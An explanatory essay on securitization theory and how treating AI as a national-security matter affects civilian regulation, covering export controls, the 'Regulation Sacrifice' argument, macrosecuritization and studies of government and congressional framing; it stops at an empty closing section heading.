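# Securitization of AI and Its Effect on Civilian Regulation

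## What securitization means and what counts as a brake on AI

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other members of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, a group now known as the Copenhagen School, developed the concept in the study of international relations in the 1990s. Scholars have since applied it to artificial intelligence, particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

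Much of the interest in AI as a case of securitization comes from a worry about regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when policymakers treat national security and leadership in AI as the same thing, they create an argument against regulation that is very hard to resist. The worry contains two claims. The first is that treating AI as a security issue takes decisions about it away from legislatures, civilian regulators and courts. The second is that AI development then goes faster, because the rules that would have slowed it are weaker or never pass. Either claim could be true without the other. A president might take a decision away from Congress and use that power to stop the release of a model, and Congress might speed up AI development without mentioning security.

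### The Copenhagen School's account

Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars at the time wanted to widen the concept of security to cover poverty, human rights and the environment. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), the Copenhagen writers kept the older, narrow meaning of security as survival, and asked how someone turns an issue in any field into a matter of survival.

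Their answer has five parts. A *securitizing actor*, usually a minister, a government or someone else with standing, declares that something is in mortal danger. The thing in danger is the *referent object*, which must have, in the book's words, "a legitimate claim to survival". It is often the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an animal species. When it is all of humanity, scholars call the process macrosecuritization. The actor claims that the referent object faces an *existential threat*, which is urgent and could end its existence. An *audience* has to accept the claim. The audience may be the public or a smaller circle of legislators, officials, judges or military and business leaders. If the audience accepts the claim, the actor can take *exceptional measures*, which the ordinary rules would have blocked or delayed.

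Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) argues that a threat to a state's sovereignty comes before every other question, because the other questions become irrelevant if sovereignty is lost. An official who calls something a security problem is therefore claiming a "special right" to use whatever means will block it. Wæver drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things as well as describe them. A person who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise. On this view, the word "security" works in a similar way, and the analyst studies what the word does rather than whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road traffic, which kills far more people each year than terrorism does but has never produced comparable emergency powers. Securitized threats can still be real, and a researcher can say that a government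 has securitized AI while also thinking that AI is dangerous.

The 1998 book places issues on a scale with three positions. A *non-political* issue is one that governments leave alone. It becomes *politicized* when it enters public policy and requires government decisions and money, subject to the usual debate and procedures. It becomes *securitized* when someone successfully presents it as a matter of survival and so takes it outside those procedures. Language models were non-political while only researchers discussed them. Hearings, draft bills and consultations politicized them. An order that bypassed those steps on the ground that the nation's survival was at stake would securitize them. Issues can also move back along the scale.

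The theory calls an attempt to securitize an issue a *securitizing move*. In the Copenhagen position, as *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory* describes it, the move becomes a securitization only when the audience accepts it. Wæver thought the possibility of failure was part of what made the act interesting, since a leader who invokes security raises the stakes and may lose. His example was Eastern Europe in 1989. Communist governments had for decades responded to unwanted change by calling it a threat to the system, but that year this stopped working, largely because the governing elites no longer believed it themselves. By this test, a president's warning that the country must win in AI or perish is evidence of a securitizing move, but evidence that the move succeeded has to come from what legislators, officials, courts or voters then tolerate.

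That evidence is harder to collect than the definition suggests. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, objected that empirical studies often cannot establish which audience matters, what follows if there are several, or when anyone has been persuaded. He also asked what acceptance could mean under a dictator. The Copenhagen School lists three conditions that make success more likely: the claim follows the recognized form of a security argument, the speaker has authority, and the alleged threat has features that readily cause alarm. These conditions help explain why a defence secretary is more convincing than a blogger, but researchers cannot use them to decide whom to interview.

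*Desecuritization* is the move from security treatment back to ordinary politics. Wæver generally preferred it and summed up the aim as "less security, more politics". He argued that during the détente of the 1970s and 1980s, Western politicians tried to persuade Eastern governments that contact with the West was a challenge they could manage by normal means, so that those governments would have fewer excuses for repression. Critics answer that some dangers, such as climate change, are grave enough to deserve emergency treatment, and the same disagreement appears in the debate on AI.

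### One AI example

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. The securitizing actors were officials of the executive branch. The referent object was the national security of the United States, particularly its military and technological lead. The threat was that China's armed forces would use the chips to build better weapons and surveillance systems. The audience included Congress, allied governments whose firms made chip-making equipment, and the American chip companies that stood to lose sales. The measure was a licence requirement, which the Department of Commerce imposed by rule.

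*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) classes the semiconductor controls, restrictions on Chinese investment in AI, and restrictions on visas for Chinese AI researchers as successful securitization. It credits the success to a general perception of strategic competition between the United States and China. This reading is reasonable but has two weaknesses. First, it infers from the controls' existence that the relevant audience accepted the threat, which is close to assuming the answer. Second, it is debatable whether the controls were exceptional. The Commerce Department used standing authority over such exports that Congress had granted the executive in a 2018 statute, and nobody suspended a law or declared an emergency.

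### Security without an emergency

That would not be a problem for a second tradition, the Paris School, whose best-known figure is the political sociologist Didier Bigo. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), which Bigo co-wrote, states the position at length. It agrees with the Copenhagen School that people make security issues and do not simply find them, but argues that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what political leaders say. In this account, security grows out of the daily work of police, customs officers, border guards, intelligence services and the private companies that handle data for them, along with the technology they use. Much of the talk that accompanies this work does not mention emergency and presents the arrangements as natural.

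Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, calls the two views the logic of exception and the logic of routine. He reports Bigo's view that security need not be about survival or urgency. Mundane bureaucratic decisions can create a sense of insecurity, and the institutions that make them then present themselves as the providers of protection. Such changes are also hard to undo. Balzacq and colleagues give the example of governments using soldiers against terrorism at home and justifying it as an exceptional response to an exceptional threat. By the time the emergency has passed, they argue, the division of labour between army and police has already shifted, and there is no earlier arrangement to return to.

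AI could be securitized through small administrative steps. An agency might add a type of chip to a control list. A testing office that used to publish its results might move into a department that classifies them. A procurement contract might require engineers working on a model to hold security clearances. None of these steps would make the news, and each might be sensible, but after a few years the people who know most about what the models can do might be unable to tell a legislative committee.

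Bourbeau thinks each logic is incomplete. The logic of exception covers only the high points, so an issue is either securitized or not, and gradual intensification is left out. The logic of routine makes every period look alike and cannot easily explain sudden change. He suggests that the two may work in sequence. A dramatic speech might start the process and routine might then entrench it, or officials might build up the practices first and politicians justify them afterwards. The chip controls have elements of both logics, since an old licensing system took on a much larger job after officials redescribed what chips were for.

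He also argues that the logic of routine gives little guidance on how to tell a security practice from any other administrative practice, which is an important problem for research on AI policy. If every form that a chip exporter fills in counts as securitization, then a great deal of ordinary trade regulation might count too, leaving nothing to compare securitization with. A workable test must be based on something firmer than a general sense that security is involved, and the legal power behind a decision is the obvious candidate.

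### Civilian brakes and security controls

A *civilian brake* is a rule or decision by a legislature, civilian regulator or court that slows, conditions or stops AI development or release. In March 2023, for example, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI withdrew its chatbot ChatGPT from the country and restored it about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. The authority acted under data protection law and cited concerns about privacy and children.

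A *security control* is a restriction that the executive imposes under national-security powers. Many are export controls, which require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or foreign person. One example is the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes it as an interim final rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025. The rule set licensing requirements for exporting advanced AI chips to much of the world, and for exporting the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, under a new president, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

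The Commerce Department is a civilian department, but its export rules still count as security controls because of the powers it uses to make them. Some cases are mixed, such as when a statute directs the executive to restrict a particular export. Congress decides that there will be a control, and the executive decides how it works.

*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. It matters for civilian brakes in the United States because a federal statute can cancel state rules on AI. Whether AI developers end up with fewer constraints depends on whether the statute replaces those rules with stricter ones, looser ones or none.

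### Four questions for every case

The theory suggests three things to look for when security treatment reaches a new field, and the regulatory worry adds another.

1. Who decides?
2. By what procedure?
3. How much is public?
4. Does the result slow the technology or speed it up?

The question of who decides comes from Wæver's view that the state and its elites define the "special right" for themselves. In practice, the body that must sign the measure decides, regardless of who made the speeches.

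Theorists have long argued about how securitization affects procedure. In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, Roe (2012) describes Claudia Aradau's view that securitization necessarily brings fast-track decision-making and creates categories of enemies. Roe replies that this holds only on one contestable reading of what security is. If he is right, calling a policy securitized does not establish that its procedure was rushed or closed, so each case needs checking. The diffusion rule was fast in one respect, because it was an interim final rule, which an agency issues before considering public comments on the text.

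As for publicity, PRIO's *Securitization, Technology and Transformation of Warfare*, a research programme that Wæver led from 2004 to 2009, described a "security state" in which power and information travel through channels that bypass public debate. *High vs. Low AGI* notes that security establishments can classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic AI programmes. But security powers don't always come with secrecy. The diffusion rule filled about forty pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and included a request for comments. Anyone could read it, whereas many decisions inside AI companies aren't public.

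Securitization theory describes a transfer of authority and a loosening of procedure, but it does not settle the question of pace. Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, criticizes the theory for falling well short of a full causal account of even those changes. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, similarly finds that the theory explains how AI got onto the security agenda but explains much less about what governments then do about it.

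The reason is that the special right lets an official block a threatening development by unusual means but leaves open which development that is. Suppose a president takes charge of AI policy, acts by order and keeps the reasons classified. If the danger is that another state will get ahead (rivalry framing), the order may remove permit requirements for data centres and direct public money to domestic developers. If the danger is the AI systems themselves or their misuse (hazard framing), the order may forbid a company to release its newest model. The decision-maker, procedure and secrecy are the same in both cases, but AI goes faster in the first and slower in the second.

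A single measure can slow AI development in one country and speed it up in another. An export control on chips slows developers in the countries that can no longer buy them. It may have no effect on training at home, or may even help it if chips that would have been exported go to domestic firms instead. It may also reduce chip makers' revenue, leaving them less to spend on the next generation of hardware. Any claim about a measure's effect on the pace of AI therefore has to specify whose AI it affects, and whether it affects development or only release.

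Legislatures and courts do not always slow AI development. A parliament can subsidize AI, and a court can strike down a safety rule. So when the executive takes over a decision, the effect on the pace of development depends on what the civilian body would have done. If a legislature was about to pass a strict licensing law, moving the matter to a security agency may remove a real brake. If the legislature had been deadlocked for years, there was no brake to remove, and a security control might be the only restriction developers face.

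## Why a security label might weaken brakes, and why it might not

For a civilian brake to work, legislators need time to write a rule, regulators need to know what AI systems can do, a civilian body needs the legal authority to act, and enough people have to accept that AI will arrive a little later as a result. Officials who treat AI as a security matter can undermine any of these conditions. But governments also use the language of security to justify licences, inspections and bans.

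### How brakes could weaken

Urgency shortens deliberation. A legislative committee normally spends months hearing from companies and critics and amending a bill, but members who believe the country has a year to secure its lead have a reason to skip those steps. Haste probably harms complicated rules more than simple ones. A licensing scheme for frontier AI needs definitions, thresholds and inspectors, whereas a repeal may need only a sentence. A ban can also be short, so haste does not always favour developers.

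Secrecy keeps facts from regulators who need them. Suppose an intelligence agency tests a model, finds that it can help an attacker break into power stations, and classifies the result. A civilian regulator who hasn't seen the result can't cite it to justify a rule. Legislators who do see such material may be unable to use it. The Parliament of Australia's *Parliament and National Security* says that when a prime minister briefs the leader of the opposition on security decisions, the briefings often bring that leader into a "cone of silence". It adds that pressure on the parties to agree can discourage parliament from using its full powers to compel information from the executive.

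Authority may also pass to agencies with different aims. *High vs. Low AGI* contrasts commercial AI, whose makers answer to regulators and the public, with state-grade AI, whose makers answer to the state and tolerate more risk in critical uses. A defence ministry might supervise strictly, but if it also wants to use the model, it is both customer and regulator, and has a reason to want the model soon.

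Rivalry also changes how people judge delay. In ordinary regulation, a six-month delay means some lost sales for a company and some inconvenience for its customers. In a race, people also see it as giving the other side six months. Since almost every brake causes some delay, opponents can use this argument against almost any rule without discussing what the rule does. The argument works even if the legislature keeps all its powers, since members can debate a safety bill in public for a year and then reject it because they think China would benefit.

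### The Regulation Sacrifice

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines this last argument at length in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than near-term oversight could add by reducing risk. A government that believes this puts off regulation until its lead is unassailable and plans to deal with the risks afterwards. Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, and asks whether deregulation would solve them. He argues that the bargain makes sense only if three things are all true:

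1. A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
2. Rules cost enough time to matter in the race.
3. The security gained by arriving first exceeds the new dangers that hasty deployment creates.

He thinks all three are false. His main evidence against lasting leads comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare different models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American AI attracted about $109 billion of private investment in 2024 and Chinese AI about $9.3 billion. He attributes the convergence to falling computing costs, the open release of many models, and researchers taking their knowledge with them when they change employers.

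These figures stop in early 2025 and measure which chatbot people prefer, not military power. Even a short lead might be decisive. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing, but they take seriously the possibility that AI systems will help build their successors, accelerating progress and giving one state a decisive advantage very quickly. In that case, being a few months ahead at the right moment could matter a great deal. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The disagreement is therefore about how much a state would gain from a short lead, which chatbot rankings don't measure.

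His evidence on the burden of rules comes mostly from other industries. After a 1992 statute and later reforms, the US Food and Drug Administration's median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9, while approvals rose. Britain's financial regulator created a "sandbox" in which firms could test products under supervision, and cut the average time to authorization by 40%. As a counterexample, he cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

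This evidence supports the modest conclusion that well-designed regulation causes less delay than bad regulation. Ten months is still a long time in AI. One of Abiri's own examples counts against him. Chinese regulators took roughly six months over the mandatory security assessment of ERNIE Bot, Baidu's chatbot. The delay shows that Chinese firms face rules too, as he argues, but also that a rule can delay a developer by half a year.

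His answer on the third point relies less on numbers. He argues that deregulation leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then to models that could help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually to systems that nobody can control. Rivals would acquire the same capabilities within months, so the country would have accepted lasting risks for a temporary advantage. If every government deregulates to get ahead, they all end up with less oversight and none of them keeps its lead. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to the bottom on safety practices and regulation. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If so, the United States would be giving up rules to win a race that China had not fully entered.

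Even if Abiri is right that the bargain is a bad one, security arguments may not be the cause of deregulation. Companies have commercial reasons to oppose rules, and some politicians oppose all regulation. Abiri himself says that the idea persists because it serves powerful interests. Some of the people who cite China would presumably oppose the same rules if China had no AI industry. To show that security arguments have an effect of their own, a researcher would need evidence that they change the minds of people who would otherwise have supported a rule.

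### Safety thresholds in defence

A security label could also weaken regulation by changing how much risk officials accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) begins with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who moved into civilian nuclear power and devised some of the first formal methods of risk analysis. A *risk threshold* is the level of risk above which someone must act. For nuclear power, Starr recommended a threshold of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he took to be roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and others should decide which to accept.

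Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this division of labour has broken down for AI. Legislatures and international bodies have not agreed on thresholds, so AI companies and AI safety organizations have promoted their own. The supposed race with China then becomes a reason to put models into military use before anyone has shown that they are dependable. They also point out that military and civilian engineers take precedents from each other's safety standards. If a defence department accepts an unreliable model for analysing targets, the weaker test may later become normal for certifying software for power grids or hospitals.

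That last step, from military adoption to civilian brakes, is a prediction about what standards bodies will do. The history in the paper also complicates its argument. Starr developed his limits amid a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, and he believed that President Truman had been right to use the bomb against Japan. Evidently, rivalry and strict safety thresholds can coexist. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, the important difference is that elected representatives and regulators had a large part in setting the nuclear thresholds.

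### The case that security can support regulation

States have a duty to protect people from violence and disaster, so officials who believe that a technology could cause mass deaths would be negligent if they did nothing. Some would respond with rules. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a government that sees AI-assisted biological weapons as a national threat. That government might require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, or tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The same reasoning could lead to licensing and compulsory testing. In each case, the main argument for the brake is a claim about security.

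Legislators may also keep control of security policy. In *Security as Politics*, Andrew Neal (2019) rejects the view that security is inherently exceptional and opposed to ordinary politics. He used archives and interviews with politicians to trace security politics from the 1980s to the present, according to the Centre for Security Research's *Book launch* (2021). Sundaram (2021), in a *Review* of the book, explains that British members of parliament used to think it was common sense to defer to the executive on security, but later became much more active, particularly in committees. Neal calls such a shift between institutions "arena migration". In his evidence, security moved from the executive into parliament, the opposite of the shift feared for AI regulation.

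PRIO's *Book review* gives the example of Parliament, which supported the invasion of Iraq in 2003, came to regret it, and in 2013 refused to support military action in Syria. A generation earlier, ministers and their security advisers would have made the decision. By analogy, a committee that takes an interest in AI for security reasons might demand test results from the government, question officials about them, and learn enough to write a better law.

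Neal studied Britain, and parliaments elsewhere may be more deferential, as the Australian account of opposition leaders and the "cone of silence" suggests. Parliamentary activity also does not necessarily mean restraint, since a committee can hold ten hearings on AI and endorse everything the government proposes, or criticize it for moving too slowly. Sundaram reports that Neal treats parliament as a place where people argue both for and against security measures, and does not present its greater activity as progress. Mello and Peters, reviewing research on parliaments and security policy, say that scholars still lack a systematic understanding of the effects of parliamentary involvement. Neal's work gives good reason to doubt that legislatures automatically lose control of a security issue, but it does not show that they will use that control to slow AI down.

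### When securitization is justified

Paul Roe and Rita Floyd both dispute that securitization is always bad. Roe, as the previous section explained, doubts that it must damage democratic procedure. Floyd asks when exceptional treatment is morally right, and in *The Morality of Security* (2019) she addresses this by adapting just war theory, which philosophers use to judge when a state may go to war and how it may fight.

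Floyd argues that securitization is just only if there is an objective existential threat, so an official's sincere belief in one is not enough. What the securitizing actor protects must also deserve protection, which she ties to basic human needs. The actor must intend to deal with the threat rather than pursue some other goal, the expected good must outweigh the expected harm, and securitization must have a reasonable chance of success compared with the alternatives. She also sets conditions on how the actor carries out the measures and when they must end. In her later book, *The Duty to Secure* (2024), she asks when securitization becomes obligatory.

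These tests help distinguish between cases that are all described as "security". A government might pass them if it suspended normal procedure to stop a plausible AI-assisted pandemic, but it would have more difficulty if it did so to keep its companies a few months ahead, since a technological lead is not a basic human need and losing it is not obviously an existential threat. The government could reply that the lead protects its citizens from domination by a hostile power, which would be a better argument if true. The main weakness in applying the theory to AI is that Floyd's first condition requires someone to establish that the threat is real, and experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are.

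### What the danger is and what response follows

Writers on AI often conflate two distinctions that help sort out these cases. The distinction between rivalry framing and hazard framing concerns what the danger is, while the one between threat-based and risk-based securitization concerns the response.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take the second distinction from research on climate policy by Olaf Corry, Thomas Diez, Mark Rhinard and others. In *threat-based securitization*, a speaker describes direct harm to something valued and calls for its defence, which can justify secrecy and action outside normal limits. In *risk-based securitization*, the speaker describes conditions that might lead to harm later and calls for precautions, safety margins and better management. In ordinary politics, people weigh the issue against other things they want. Corry called the risk-based version "riskification"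 and distinguished it from securitization. He had good reason to do so under a strict reading of the Copenhagen School's definition, which requires exceptional measures.

Rivalry and hazards can each be associated with either threats or risks. The natural pairing is rivalry with threats and hazards with risks, because a rival is an identifiable enemy and a risk often has no enemy behind it.

| | Threat-based response | Risk-based response |
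|---|---|---|
| **Rivalry framing** | In 2024 a US congressional advisory commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. | A government requires AI companies to improve their cybersecurity so that a rival state cannot copy their models (hypothetical). |
| **Hazard framing** | A government registers, monitors and controls every AI system above a certain level of capability (hypothetical). | President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. |

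The commission's proposal would speed up AI development. Compulsory cybersecurity would slow developers a little, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that it could make everyone safer, because a model that a rival state cannot steal is also harder for terrorists to obtain. A government's worry about a rival is therefore not enough to predict whether it will loosen or tighten the rules.

The hazard examples differ mainly in who would be in charge. Government control of every powerful system would be a very strong restriction, but security agencies might run it with little scrutiny. The Biden order looks more like the reporting duties that regulators impose on drug makers and airlines. The president imposed it without new legislation from Congress, relying partly on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents economic powers for national defence. This made the order quicker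 to create but also easier to remove, and his successor revoked it in January 2025.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk-based responses and hope that AI will eventually become a matter for conventional policymaking. They acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. A more practical difficulty for civilian brakes is that precautions compete with other goals, and a legislator who regards AI as one risk among many may decide that economic growth matters more.

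### Threats to all of humanity

Some scientists and campaigners have presented AI as a danger to everyone, across borders. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was an attempt at macrosecuritization, with humanity as the referent object. If the great powers accepted such a claim, they might agree to slow AI down together, so that none would need to worry about a rival that kept going.

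States have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind. In his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, Nathan Sears (2023) found that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and then act on it, so the decision falls to the most powerful states. Officials in those states hear one account of security in which humanity faces a common danger and states must restrain themselves, and another in which the nation faces an enemy and must become stronger. When relations between the powers are hostile, the national account tends to prevail.

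Buzan and Wæver, cited by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, explain this by arguing that people identify more durably with states and civilizations than with humanity, perhaps because a state has outsiders to define itself against. There is also a practical difference, since a defence ministry already has staff and a budget for dealing with a foreign army, while no comparable institution exists for defending the species.

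*Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies Sears's argument to AI. It criticizes an essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued that the United States must stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence. The post objects that Aschenbrenner is helping to create the race he claims to describe, because officials who believe him will act in ways that alarm Chinese officials. This is plausible, but an essay can have this effect only if officials on both sides read the situation in the same way, and its influence is hard to separate from that of the chip controls and military tensions that already existed.

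Other researchers explain the failures differently. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) studies the atomic bomb. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, says that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it was an existential threat. The author thinks the same may be true of AI. Uchaev and Kvartalnov, in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, compare the 1940s talks on international control of atomic energy, including the failed American Baruch Plan, with the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. They conclude that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" global threats, or roughly, to treat them as permanent. If either explanation is right, better relations between Washington and Beijing might not be enough for an agreement on AI.

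National security concerns can also lead states towards a common solution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point to biological weapons. The United States gave up its programme partly because it feared the weapons would spread to its adversaries, and states later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. A government might similarly restrict dangerous AI at home for selfish reasons and seek a treaty later. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. But it shows that a great power can restrain itself during a rivalry when it thinks a weapon would do it more harm than good.

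### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation shows how rivalry and hazard framing could pull a legislator in opposite directions. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a legislator supports a safety rule if

h·H > c + r·L

H is the harm the rule would prevent, c is its domestic cost, and L is the part of the country's lead the rule would give up. The weights h and r represent how much the legislator cares about the hazard and the rivalry. With H set to 10 and c to 4, the table shows what happens as the other values change.

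| h | r | L | Harm avoided (h·H) | Total cost (c + r·L) | Legislator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 | Supports |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 | Opposes |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 13 | Supports |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 7 | Supports |

In the first row, the legislator supports the rule. In the second, a campaign about China has tripled the weight the legislator puts on rivalry, and the legislator opposes the rule, although neither the rule nor the facts about it have changed. With h at 1 and L at 3, the legislator stops supporting the rule once r reaches 2. In the third row, the legislator has also become more worried about the hazard and supports the rule again. Someone who wants the rule to pass could therefore try to raise fear of the technology without trying to reduce fear of China.

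The last row corresponds to Abiri's approach. He argues that L is smaller than legislators think, because leads are short-lived and good rules cause little delay. He doesn't ask them to care less about China. If L falls from 3 to 1, the legislator supports the rule even with rivalry at its higher weight. An agreement between the great powers could lower L further. If China adopted an equivalent rule and the United States could verify it, L might be close to zero, and r would hardly matter. This is why the failure that Sears describes is so damaging to regulation. States that distrust each other find it hard to make the agreement that would remove their main reason for opposing the rule.

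The calculation leaves out party leaders, donors and voters. It treats h and r as separate, but a single speech about Chinese hackers using AI could raise both. It treats H as known, but the evidence about harm may be classified or may not exist yet. It takes the rule as fixed, but legislators bargain and might weaken the rule until L is small enough for a majority to accept. Most importantly, it assumes that the legislator has a vote. If the executive has already taken over the decision, a security agency may still weigh harm against lead, but its officials may give h and r quite different values and need not publish them.

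## What speeches, reports and company submissions show

Researchers can count how often officials, scientists and companies write about China's progress and about the hazards of AI, but nobody can observe how much weight a legislator gives to either. A securitizing move consists mostly of words, so documents are the natural place to look for one. People who call AI a matter of national security usually also ask for something, so the documents show what they wanted.

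### The language of government

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells collected 25 American *speech acts*, the field's term for statements that try to do something as well as describe it. The texts came from government institutions, technical and scientific organizations, CNN and the *New York Times*. They labeled passages in each text with codes such as "regulation" or "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading, for a total of 30. They then used software to count how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

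The most common code was "security", with 1,367 uses, but the pairings between codes are more informative. The table uses the article's counts to show how often three ways of describing danger appeared alongside "regulation" and "militarization". The percentages are shares of each code's total.

| Code | Total uses | With "regulation" | With "militarization" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 1,135 | 66 (5.8%) | 27 (2.4%) |
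| Threat | 383 | 7 (1.8%) | 11 (2.9%) |
| Adversary | 255 | 1 (0.4%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Passages about an adversary almost never discussed regulation. One would expect this if framing AI as a rivalry draws attention away from civilian rules, but leaving regulation out of a passage is not the same as arguing against it.

The article's clearest contrast is between two official documents. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also count 696 references to China in the commission's report, which they take as a sign of threat-based securitization. They cite the interim report of November 2019, which was far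 shorter than the final report of 2021, so the count of 696 needs checking.

The sample cannot show what share of government talk about AI concerns security, because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells searched for documents that explicitly linked AI to national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They took these from the websites of departments such as State and Homeland Security, and deliberately kept texts that contradicted one another. Two of the 25 texts contained no security argument. The article describes no search of congressional debates and reports no test of whether a second coder would have labelled the passages the same way.

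The reason the two documents differ is also unclear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells favour an institutional explanation, in which defence and security bodies look for enemies because that is their job, while civilian departments look for risks to manage. They also consider whether the president's party explains the difference, since most of the threat-based texts date from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this evidence inconclusive because Trump's orders varied. His February 2019 order had a section on protecting the American advantage in AI, while his December 2020 order, on trustworthy AI in government, used language closer to that of risk.

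One document came from a security commission that reported under Trump and the other from the White House under Biden, so both explanations predict the contrast between them, and comparing the two cannot settle the matter. Coding Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI would be a better test, because it would keep the president the same and change the subject to security.

A document's subject may by itself explain much of its "militarization" figure. The highest in the article, 43.7%, comes from *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a 2020 report by the Congressional Research Service, which is a non-partisan research office and not a defence agency.

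The answer matters for civilian limits on AI because, if institutions determine the language, moving AI policy into a security agency would change how officials describe the problem and probably which solutions they consider. If party determines it, the language would change when a different party won an election, whichever agency handled AI policy.

### What members of Congress posted

Messages from legislators are closer to the decisions that produce statutes. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared Twitter (now X) posts about AI by members of Congress with public posts that used the hashtag #AI, from January 2017 to December 2019. He also included articles from the *New York Times*, and searched all the texts for keywords from three frames. The *ethics* frame covers social harms such as bias, the *innovation* frame covers economic benefits,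 and the *competition* frame, which is close to rivalry framing, covers the contest with China. A message could fit several frames or none.

| Source | All AI items | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4,895,518 | 242,804 (5%) | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| Congress | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| *New York Times* | 5,773 | 3,921 (68%) | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) |

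The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article has more chances to contain a keyword. In Congress, the competition frame was the least common, but it grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of AI messages over the three years. The ethics frame grew faster, from almost nothing to about half, so talk of China did not displace talk of harm in this period. Members who post about bias may still vote against a rule on it.

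Schiff also wanted to know who was leading whom. His basic model was a regression on weekly totals:

C<sub>t</sub> = α + β·P<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

C<sub>t</sub> and P<sub>t</sub> are the numbers of congressional and public messages in week t, and β measures how closely the two move together. Busy weeks tend to follow other busy weeks, which makes the remainder, e<sub>t</sub>, a problem in an ordinary regression. Schiff therefore modelled e<sub>t</sub> with ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average), which allows for trends and for effects that carry over between weeks.

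When public messages rose by one standard deviation, congressional messages about AI were 22.4% above their weekly average. The figure was 20.2% for the innovation frame. The estimates for ethics (13.1%) and competition (3.7%) were not statistically significant. Congress appeared to have very little influence on the public. A second technique, vector autoregression, modeled each of the three sources using the previous two weeks of all three and produced much the same pattern.

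Public attention therefore preceded or accompanied attention in Congress only for AI in general and for its economic side. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to experts instead on geopolitical and military questions. That would fit the Copenhagen School's view of security as a matter for elites, but the evidence is weak. Congress averaged only 0.81 competition messages a week, too few to detect any but a large effect. Schiff also warns that an outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post. In addition, people who use #AI are not typical voters.

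The data end almost three years before the release of ChatGPT and the first broad controls on AI chips. Schiff thought it plausible that the competition frame would keep growing after 2019, and he notes that AI safety has since become a prominent frame. A count starting in 2023 could show whether concerns about China and about harm still rise together, now that Congress has AI bills to pass or reject.

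### What companies asked for in 2025

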